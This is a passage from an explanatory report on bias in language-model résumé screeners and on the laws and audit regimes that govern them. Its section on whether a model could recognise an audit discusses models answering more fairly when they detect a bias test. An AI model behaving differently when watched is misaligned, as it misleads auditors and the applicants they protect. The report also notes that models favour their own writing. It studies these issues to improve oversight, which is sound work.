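A traditional résumé screener is trained on past applicants whom people have rated. A language model can rate applicants from written instructions alone, without those earlier ratings. Gaebler and colleagues built a simple screener this way for their Texas teaching applications. They gave the model the job requirements, an applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked it to summarise the applicant's qualifications, to rate experience, professionalism and fit, and to give an overall rating from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). An employer would only need to add a cut-off, such as interviewing everyone rated 4 or higher.

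Building such a tool involves choosing a base model, a prompt, job criteria, an output format and a cut-off. The vendor may make some of these choices and the employer the rest, and each can change who gets an interview. In the Texas data, lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 reversed which racial groups passed at higher rates.

Changing the base model can have a much larger effect. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same instruction and the same invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 approved 91 percent of the applications and GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent. An employer that switched from GPT-oss-120b to GPT-3.5 and changed nothing else would interview seven times as many people.

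### How a paired-résumé test works

A paired-résumé test changes only the details that signal an applicant's group. Social scientists have long used it on human employers, by sending them fictitious applications under different names. Gaebler and colleagues adapted it to language models in six steps:

1. They started with the 801 real applications.
2. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and other clues, such as a mention of a husband or wife.
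3. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Each version had matching pronouns and one of 20 names strongly associated with its group.
4. They asked the models to identify the applicants' race and sex, to check that the signals worked. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time.
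5. They ran every version through the same screening prompt.
6. They compared the groups' average ratings. Every group had the same 801 sets of qualifications, so any difference had to come from the signals or from chance.

The team tested eight models, all from early 2024 or before. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants, though the racial gaps were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the team also tried rewording the prompt, leaving out the interview transcripts, moving the job to a mostly white school district in West Virginia, and telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The gaps stayed much the same.

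The method is simple but easy to get wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe an error in a side experiment that appeared to show that a reworded prompt put Black applicants 0.42 points behind white ones on a five-point scale. Their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect almost disappeared.

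### Which applicants the models favoured

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 24,024 pairs of applicants per model for race and 48,048 for sex. The table shows results for seven of the models they tested. A positive number means the model approved white applicants, or men, more often.

| Model | Released | Share approved | White minus Black (percentage points) | Men minus women (percentage points) |
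|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

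Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. None of their 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, but their only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5, which Gaebler and colleagues found leaned towards women and minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions of it, and one team supplied full résumés and interview transcripts while the other supplied short structured profiles. Whatever explains the difference, the two results together don't support a general claim that GPT-3.5 favours white men.

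The gaps are also smaller than they first appear. Of the 27 race and sex gaps that Gao and colleagues measured, only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women produced an impact ratio below four-fifths, about 0.79 for men. GPT-3.5 approved about 92 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.98. Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 reproduced the discrimination found among human employers, because its gap of 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points in a large field experiment. But in the best-known field experiment on human employers, white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, a ratio of 0.67. GPT-3.5 looks worse if one counts rejections, since it rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than white applicants.

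The average gap can also be near zero when a model treats many paired applicants differently. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 12 percent of the racial pairs, but it favored the white applicant in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421, so the average gap was close to zero. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, because a model can give different answers to the same request, but such variation can still cause an applicant to be rejected.

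*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five older models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1 to 3 percent, whether its prompt described an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. GPT-4o-mini had approved women more often in Gao and colleagues' test, but here, when prompted as a recruiter, it estimated $899 more for men.

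Part of that gap came from wording. Besides names and pronouns, the versions had different descriptions, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues held the description fixed in 300 of the résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. A tool that used one model both to shortlist people and to suggest their pay could therefore favour women in shortlisting and men in pay.

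The newest models showed the least bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models that were current in mid-2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The hiring test used only 12 invented résumés. The study is still good evidence about names and short prompts, but it doesn't show that tools built on these models are fair.

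### What happens when the prompt becomes more realistic

A short research prompt may leave out the details that cause a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first found almost no bias with simple hiring prompts that warned against discrimination. They then kept the warnings and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

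When the prompt included Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted it. Whenever a gap appeared in their experiments, it favoured Black over white applicants or women over men.

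The commercial models showed these gaps when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning first, but returned when it also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. An employer might add that instruction without expecting it to affect racial gaps, because it doesn't mention race.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they altered the applicant's race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read only these explanations would have seen no sign that race or sex had affected the decision.

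Hiding names does not reliably solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers greatly reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by altering the signals for race and sex inside open models. An employer that only rents access to a commercial model can't do this.

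These findings and those of Gaebler and colleagues both suggest that a warning in the prompt is weak protection once the model has realistic material. The two studies seem to conflict because Gaebler and colleagues changed the prompt and the school district with little effect. But their first prompt already contained a detailed job description and a full application, and it produced a gap that an anti-discrimination instruction did not remove.

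### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of model. Besides models that write answers, researchers have tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these on résumés of white men and of Black, Asian or Hispanic men. White candidates took an average of 61 to 84 percent of the top places, depending on the comparison and the type of job. Many of the models that answered "yes" or "no" tended to favor non-white candidates instead.

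The choice of signal also affects the result. A name can suggest income or education as well as race, and an alumni network or a language has different associations. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a study of medical advice, describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different signals for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal.

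The result also depends on whether the researcher asks for separate ratings or a ranking. Suppose a model would rate an application 4 out of 5 under any name. If the researcher submits the versions separately, they all get a 4 and show no gap. If the researcher submits them together and demands a strict ranking, one must come first, and a trivial preference or the order of the list will decide which. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the models tied every set of identical applications. When the applications differed in quality, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or sex that they measured.

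Some employers ask the model to score each applicant on arrival, while others ask it to pick, say, the best five out of 50. A test should use the same type of question, prompt, criteria and cut-off as the employer, because a good result under one setup is weak evidence about another.

### What paired tests and impact ratios each detect

An impact ratio measures outcomes for real applicants, while a paired test isolates the effect of a signal such as a name, so a tool can easily pass one and fail the other.

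Suppose a tool scores applications out of 100, deducts five points from anyone with a woman's name, and advances everyone who ends up with at least 70. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the women happen to be better qualified:

| | Would score 70 or more without a deduction | Would score 75 or more without a deduction | Actually advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 women | 60 | 40 | 40 |

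Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 1.00. An auditor then submits all 200 applications twice, first under men's names and then under women's. Under men's names, 100 advance (40 of the men's applications and 60 of the women's), or 50%. Under women's names, 68 advance (28 of the men's and 40 of the women's), or 34%. The published ratio does not reflect this gap of 16 percentage points.

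The reverse is also possible. Suppose another tool ignores names but favors unbroken employment, and advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.60. The paired test shows no gap, because changing the name on an application doesn't change the employment history. The tool's fairness depends on whether unbroken employment predicts good work, which neither test measures.

Gaebler and colleagues saw some of this in their own data. GPT-3.5's impact ratios at a cut-off of 4 favoured white applicants, though the estimates were imprecise, but in the paired test the model rated the Black and Hispanic versions higher. When the team removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. They also trained a simple statistical model that guessed applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the redacted text.

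For this reason, a paired test usually understates the ways a tool can disadvantage a group. It changes a few signals and leaves dialect, career breaks and past jobs unchanged. It may also create applicants unlike almost any real ones, such as a man whose whole history is typical of women in his field. An auditor who changes more details makes the applicants more believable but can no longer be sure which detail caused the gap, as with Keita and colleagues' "people manager".

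An auditor also can't compare a gap in percentage points directly with the four-fifths rule, because the impact ratio depends on how selective the employer is. A 12-point gap gives a ratio of 0.79 when the selection rates are 56 and 44 percent, but 0.40 when they are 20 and 8 percent.

### Whether a model could recognise an audit

Four identical résumés under four different names look like a test, and if a model answers more carefully when it detects one, a paired test could make it seem fairer than it is in use. An impact ratio calculated from past applicants avoids this problem because it uses results from actual screening.

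Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests had been for. The models described 89 percent of the obvious side-by-side tests as checks for fairness or bias. They described only 2 percent that way when the researchers had disguised the test by varying the applicants' quality, and none of the requests that contained a single application. (When the researchers instead offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked "fairness" for 70 percent of the disguised tests, but also for 74 percent of similar requests that compared no demographic groups. The list itself probably suggested the answer.)

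The models gave every candidate the same rank in the obvious tests, and did so again when otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The researchers also found no significant gap in the disguised hiring tests, where a hidden preference should have appeared. These results suggest that the models were not treating candidates equally only because they recognised a test.

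The evidence for concern comes from outside hiring. In Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models allocating charitable aid produced larger disparities when the prompts disguised the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran reran those materials on their five models and found disparities in the same direction, but their estimates were too imprecise to confirm the result. So far there is little evidence that models show less bias in hiring audits than in ordinary use, though few researchers have looked. Auditors can reduce the risk with little effort by submitting applications one at a time through the employer's normal system.

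### When the provider changes the model

Many hiring tools send each application to a model on another company's servers, and that company can change the model at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how such changes affect an audit. The language models in the study made investment decisions rather than hiring decisions, choosing whether to fund start-ups whose founders differed only in sex, origin and university.

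Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service that Facchini had used. The fourth had the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The models that replaced the others also favoured these founders, to varying degrees. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes, according to their own documents.

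A New York bias audit is valid for a year, and the model tested could easily be replaced before the audit expires. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording which version produced each answer. An employer or vendor can avoid unexpected model changes by running a downloadable model on its own servers, but would still need a new test if it changed the prompt.

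### When applicants use AI too

Applicants increasingly write their applications with the same models that employers use to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. The models favoured résumés they had written over equivalent human ones 67 to 82 percent of the time, according to a summary in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026). Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist.

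Pagan and colleagues found a smaller effect in a more realistic setting. They had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of them score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer was 0.12 points. In that setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own letters, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own an extra 0.22 points.

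Letters written by small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst with every evaluator. In the least favourable combination, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. Most applicants would never know, and New York's required results wouldn't show it either, because they group applicants by sex and race, not by the software they used.

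### What human reviewers do with the model's advice

Many employers have a person make the final decision, and some tell lawyers and auditors that this puts their software outside the law. That argument depends on the person exercising independent judgment. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online, who had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. The participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations the researchers had designed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

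For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a reviewer chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely in favour of white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
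| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, the reviewers favoured neither group. When the recommendations were moderately biased, the reviewers reproduced the bias almost exactly, and they resisted severe bias only a little. Even reviewers who called the recommendations poor often followed them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

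This setting made it easy for reviewers to follow the software's advice. The main candidates were equally good, so reviewers could use the advice to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate, and they had no stake in whom they chose. An experienced recruiter who had more time and was choosing between clearly different candidates might well disagree with the software more often.

A tool can also influence reviewers without recommending anyone. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts largely the same but slightly altered the evaluative language, mostly in the extreme cases. When another language model made hiring decisions from these summaries, the changes made its decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. Nghiem and colleagues warn that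 ordinary fairness audits might miss this. A written summary also has no selection rate, so an auditor would have to measure the decisions people made after reading it.

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, human reviewers made every final choice. An employer with similar reviewers could truthfully say that a human had made each decision, even if the software had largely determined the racial makeup of the successful candidates.

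## Audit mandates for general-purpose models in hiring

Suppose an AI company rents out one language model, and three vendors build hiring tools on it, each with its own prompt. Of the 500 employers that use these tools, 250 buy from vendor A, 200 from vendor B and 50 from vendor C. Each employer adds its own job criteria and sets the minimum score for an interview.

If all 500 employers hired in New York, Local Law 144 would make each one responsible for having an audit done. In practice, each vendor would probably commission one pooled audit, and its customers would post copies. An employer that interviews the top 2 percent of applicants would then publish the same ratios as one that interviews the top half. Employers that gave the score no more weight than an interview would not have to post anything. The company that made the base model would have no duties under the law.

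Sharing a model also creates a risk that no single employer's audit can detect. Suppose a capable applicant applies to ten of these employers, and each has a 50 percent chance of screening her out. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 1,000. If the base model underrates something in her résumé and all ten tools inherit the error, the chance could be as high as one in two. Every employer's impact ratios could be 1.00 in both cases. Different prompts and cut-offs would reduce this risk, but nobody would know by how much, because Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to compare results across employers.

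### Dividing the duties

| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | The model, its updates, and when old versions disappear | Employers' criteria and applicants' sex and race |
| Vendor | The prompt, the form of the score, and how recruiters see the ranking | Final hiring decisions, and often applicants' sex and race |
| Employer | The cut-off, the weight of the score, and the final decision | The vendor's prompt, the model version, and other employers' results |

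New York puts the whole duty on employers, who know least about the software. Auditing each employer on its own records would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 500 employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the tool advances 20 percent of both in the long run. About 200 of the employers would get a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 by chance.

A model's developer could run one test for everyone who uses the model in hiring, but that would be the least informative test. Karvonen and Marks found that models with almost no bias under short prompts developed large gaps between demographic groups once the prompt included a real company's details. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model passed a generic hiring test while a vendor's tool built on that model treated groups of applicants very differently. If the model is free to download, the developer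 may not even know who uses it for hiring.

That leaves the vendor as the best party to carry the main audit. It controls the prompt and holds scores from many employers, and there are three vendors to supervise instead of 500 employers. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, so someone else should pick the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment. A sensible split would look something like this:

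- The developer gives each version of the model a permanent identifier, announces changes in advance, and keeps the old version running while vendors test the new one.
- The vendor pays for an outside audit of its tool, at the cut-offs its customers actually use.
- The employer declares that it uses the tool and at what cut-off, supplies applicants' sex and race where it has them, and reports how each group fares up to the job offer.

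The auditor's choice of data should depend on how many applicants the employer has. If there are thousands, the auditor can use the employer's own records. An employer with 60 applicants has too few records to learn much from, so the auditor should run a larger standard set of applications through the tool, using that employer's settings.

An employer that writes its own screening prompt for a chatbot instead of buying a vendor's tool should take on the vendor's duties. The EU's AI Act already does this by treating a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening applicants, as the "provider" of a high-risk system.

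Splitting duties lets each party blame the others. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, tries to address this. As introduced, the bill set out how courts should allocate fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Developers are not liable when a deployer uses the technology in a way they did not intend, advertise or contract for, according to a later staff note (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). That is fair to a developer whose customer misuses a product, but a company could also avoid liability by writing "not for hiring decisions" into its terms of service while still collecting fees from hiring vendors. It would be better to base liability on whom the developer knowingly supplies.

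The city also has limited jurisdiction over vendors, but it can get around much of this problem by forbidding employers to use a tool unless its vendor has filed an audit. A vendor in Texas that didn't file one would lose its New York customers.

### When an update makes an audit stale

New York's audits are valid for a year, but a rented model can become unavailable sooner, as Facchini found. A yearly audit can also combine results from two versions of a model. For example, a tool might advance 50 percent of men all year, but 45 percent of women for the first nine months and 35 percent for the last three, after the developer updates the model. If applications arrive evenly, the yearly rate for women is 42.5 percent, which is 0.85 of the men's rate, while the ratio for the version now in use is 0.70.

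How much an auditor has to redo depends on what changed:

| What changed | Who changed it | What the auditor has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Developer | Test every vendor's tool again, and keep the new version's records separate |
| The prompt or scoring scale | Vendor | The same, for that vendor only |
| The job criteria | Employer | Run a sample of applications under the new criteria |
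| The cut-off | Employer | Recalculate the ratios from stored scores |
| The weight recruiters give the score | Employer | Recalculate group rates at later stages |

Requiring a full outside audit after every update would be expensive. If the developer updated the model four times a year, three vendors would need 12 audits a year, and 500 employers auditing separately would need 2,000. Vendors would then have a strong reason to stay on an old model, even though the newest models showed the least bias in the paired-résumé tests.

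A quick retest is much cheaper. A vendor could keep 4,000 test applications, each in a man's and a woman's version, and run them all after an update. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, one model gave the two applicants different answers in 12 percent of the pairs that differed by race. At that rate, 4,000 pairs would measure the average gap between men and women to within about 1.1 percentage points. The retest takes 8,000 requests, which would cost $80 at an assumed one cent each. The auditor's time would cost far more, but most of that time goes into building the original test.

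The vendor should also count how many individual decisions changed between versions. Some will change even when the same version is rerun, so the vendor needs to run the old version twice to see how much variation is normal. It can only do that if the developer hasn't switched the old version off.

The law would then need a trigger for a full audit. The EU's AI Act requires a provider to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", so the vendor first judges whether an update counts. New York's experience with employers who judged their own tools suggests that this will work poorly. A numerical trigger, such as a change of two percentage points in the gap between groups or a set share of reversed decisions, would be harder to dispute, though any such number would be somewhat arbitrary. Vendors could also tune their tools to the test set, so the auditor should keep part of it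 secret.

### Finding out who uses the tools

Gerchick and colleagues end their study of the published audits with ten recommendations, several of which address how hard the audits were to find. They recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would also post their audits at a standard web address and keep the old ones up when they add new ones. The reports would be machine-readable, accessible to people who use assistive technology, and labeled with the tool's version number, the date of first use and the dates of the data.

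This would cost little. The serious objection is that a permanent, searchable collection of impact ratios would greatly help anyone planning a lawsuit, so employers that are borderline cases under the law would try harder to avoid being covered.

A register of audits also doesn't show which employers should have filed an audit. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit before they start using a tool, and point to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, where organisations that spend federal grants file their audits. But an employer that considers itself exempt wouldn't register. The agency could fix this by requiring vendors to file customer lists. In the worked case, three lists would give it 500 names, and if 40 of those employers had registered, it could write to the other 460.

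Vendors will object that their customer lists are confidential, but they could file the lists privately with the agency. The lists would also have to show which customers use the scoring feature, because many buy the software and leave it off. Registration could also mislead applicants, who may take it for official approval even if nobody reviews the filings. If officials do review each one, small employers will have to wait for permission to hire.

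### Defining the scope

The broader definition that Wright and colleagues propose, based on the software's purpose, would remove the easiest way to avoid Local Law 144. It is still too narrow for language models, because it covers only scores and rankings. Vendor C's tool might write a paragraph about each applicant without producing a score, and the wording of that paragraph can influence the recruiter. A definition that included such summaries would cover nearly all hiring software built on these models, but it would also cover a manager who pastes one CV into a chatbot, which no agency could realistically police. Limiting the audit requirement to tools that vendors sell for hiring, or that an employer uses on more than a set number of applicants a year, would exclude most such cases.

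Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. That wording seems as vague as New York's, but the attorney general's draft rules put the burden of proof on the employer. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output about a person and the outcome was consistent with that output, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The employer can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

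The Chamber reasonably objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Suppose the software recommends 30 percent of applicants and a recruiter picks 30 percent by an unrelated method. They will agree on 58 percent of applicants by chance (9 percent that both accept and 49 percent that both reject), and the presumption would cover all of those decisions. Still, it makes sense for the employer to produce the records that could settle the matter, because the applicant has none. In New York, nobody checks an employer's claim that a human made the decision.

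### Better measurements and better access

Impact ratios calculated at each employer's real cut-off would replace ratios calculated at the median score, which hardly any employer uses as its cut-off. For a vendor with 500 employers and several jobs at each, this could mean thousands of tables, many covering so few people that a reader might identify them. The vendor could instead publish how the ratios vary across its customers. It could report, for example, that 30 of the 120 employers with enough applicants fell below 0.8. The regulator would receive the exact ratios for each employer. Applicants would lose a useful figure for the company they are applying to, but small employers can't produce a reliable one anyway.

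Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to publish upper and lower limits for each ratio that account for applicants whose sex or race is unknown. For a tool like Eightfold's, where that is most applicants, the limits will be so wide that they look useless, but they will accurately reflect what the audit can establish. The risk is that employers respond by pressing applicants to disclose their sex or race when they would rather not.

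They propose that companies let auditors run arbitrary tests through a remote connection, without handing over the model's internal parameters. This would help the auditors whom vendors refused data. But a vendor that rents its model can't grant more access than it has, so a law that gave auditors the right to look inside the model would have to bind the developer. Developers would worry about trade secrets and security. For hiring, auditors probably only need to be able to submit any application to the vendor's finished tool at an employer's settings, which requires nothing from the developer.

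Three further recommendations are less technical. Audits should cover more groups, including disabled and older applicants, and should name the people responsible for acting on the results. Auditors who give an overall verdict should follow published guidelines, so that "pass" means the same thing from every auditing firm. However, a standard verdict would be even more attractive to advertise, and advertising a pass is already a problem when the criteria are lenient.

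Gerchick and colleagues write that many of their recommendations would be hard to implement, and that even all of them together would probably not be enough to make audits effective.

### A minimum ratio and protection from lawsuits

Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio, even one that is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". Such a minimum would address the most basic complaint about Local Law 144, that nothing happens after a bad result.

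A hard floor of 0.8 would be a mistake. It would fail the 200 employers in the example above whose tool was unbiased. Also requiring the gap to be statistically significant would cut that number to about 25. A floor would carry a new legal risk too, because the Justice Department now argues that changing a hiring practice to alter its racial results can itself be discrimination. A low and statistically significant ratio would work better as a trigger for an investigation, in which the vendor would have to explain the gap and look for an equally accurate tool with a smaller gap.

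Employers will resist publishing anything that starts an investigation or a lawsuit, so *Null Compliance* also raises the idea of a safe harbour for those who disclose. A safe harbour could protect an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 every year and changes nothing, so it should expire unless the employer acts on the result. The city can't offer much protection by itself, because it can't block claims under federal or state law.

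States have tried weaker versions. In Colorado, until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a company wait until it is caught to fix a violation. California's civil rights regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. This rewards testing without promising immunity, which seems better. By contrast, Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

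To give applicants more choice in how they are assessed, Wright and colleagues also propose that every applicant be able to opt out of the software and that employers report how their human reviewers treat each group. Opt-outs could be expensive for an employer with 50,000 applications. The reporting need not be expensive, because reviewers could assess a random sample of a few hundred applications without seeing the scores.

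### The law elsewhere in December 2026

None of the four other laws below requires an outside bias audit of hiring tools.

| Law | Status | Who has duties | Outside audit? | What becomes public | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Hiring duties start on 2 December 2027 | Providers (usually vendors) and employers | No, providers assess their own hiring tools | An entry in an EU database | National authorities |
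| Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers | No | A notice that the tool is in use | Attorney general |
| California's privacy regulations | Rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 | Larger businesses that let software decide without human involvement | No | No results, only notices to applicants | Privacy agency and attorney general |
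| Illinois HB 3773 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Employers | No | No results, only notices to workers and applicants | Department of Human Rights |

Three of the four changed or first took effect in 2026. The EU postponed its hiring duties in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Illinois's law, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect, bars employers from using AI with discriminatory results and requires them to notify people when they use AI in hiring decisions. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act in May, before it had applied. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains that businesses had criticised the old act's risk-management and impact-assessment duties, and that the new one relies on disclosure and individual rights instead. A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for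 the data the tool used, correct mistakes in it, and request human review. These rights may help the applicant, but the new law doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

California's rules have a much narrower scope. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Employers covered by the rules must normally offer applicants an opt-out or a human appeal. There is an exception for tools that only assess ability to do the job, if they work and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would be wise to test both conditions. California's rules may therefore lead to some accuracy testing, which New York doesn't require, though employers can keep the results private.

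A company that hires in New York City, California, Colorado and Illinois needs a separate legal opinion on the same software for each place. At one of vendor A's customers, for example, a recruiter reads every application along with a score and then decides. New York City's law applies if the score counts for more than any other factor, and Colorado's applies if the score affected the outcome. California's probably doesn't apply. Illinois's applies in any case, because the employer must tell applicants that it uses AI even if the tool doesn't discriminate.

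This is the strongest part of the business case against local rules. In the Colorado letter, Crenshaw complains that the state's rules diverge needlessly from other state and federal frameworks and take effect shortly after the final version will be published. The Chamber reasonably asks for at least 12 months to comply and an estimate of compliance costs, which the state has not produced. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules.

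Some of the Chamber's other objections matter more for audits. The draft is written as if employers know where their vendors got any data about an applicant, but an employer two contracts away from the source may not. The draft would also let applicants obtain their own scores, and the Chamber warns that people could use the scores to work out how a proprietary model functions. That is possible, but researchers who collected enough scores could also check the tool for bias.

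The complaint about inconsistency supports common definitions and a common audit that every state accepts more than it supports having no audits. Yet federal attempts to override state laws have mostly offered nothing in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, which can block them even though an executive order can't repeal them. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement in Colorado was suspended in October because of a suit that the AI company xAI had brought against the repealed act. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still treated 1 January as the deadline, so employers have to prepare for it. Transformer reported in *The strongest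 AI bills yet* (2026) that the three main bills on frontier AI in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six large technology companies also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors are to examine the companies' own safety controls, so they could approve the developer in the worked case even if no one had checked how the 500 employers' tools treat applicants.

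### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Local Law 144 imposes no duties on it as a vendor, but a lawsuit might. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, and Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. It now includes claims that Workday's tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

In June 2026 Lin let most of the later additions proceed too. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin held the company could be liable because it allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Many AI companies have their headquarters there, so a state law might reach vendors that New York City can't. The article also reports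 that Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using substitutes for disability, such as gaps in employment, a kind of screening that New York City's audits would not detect.

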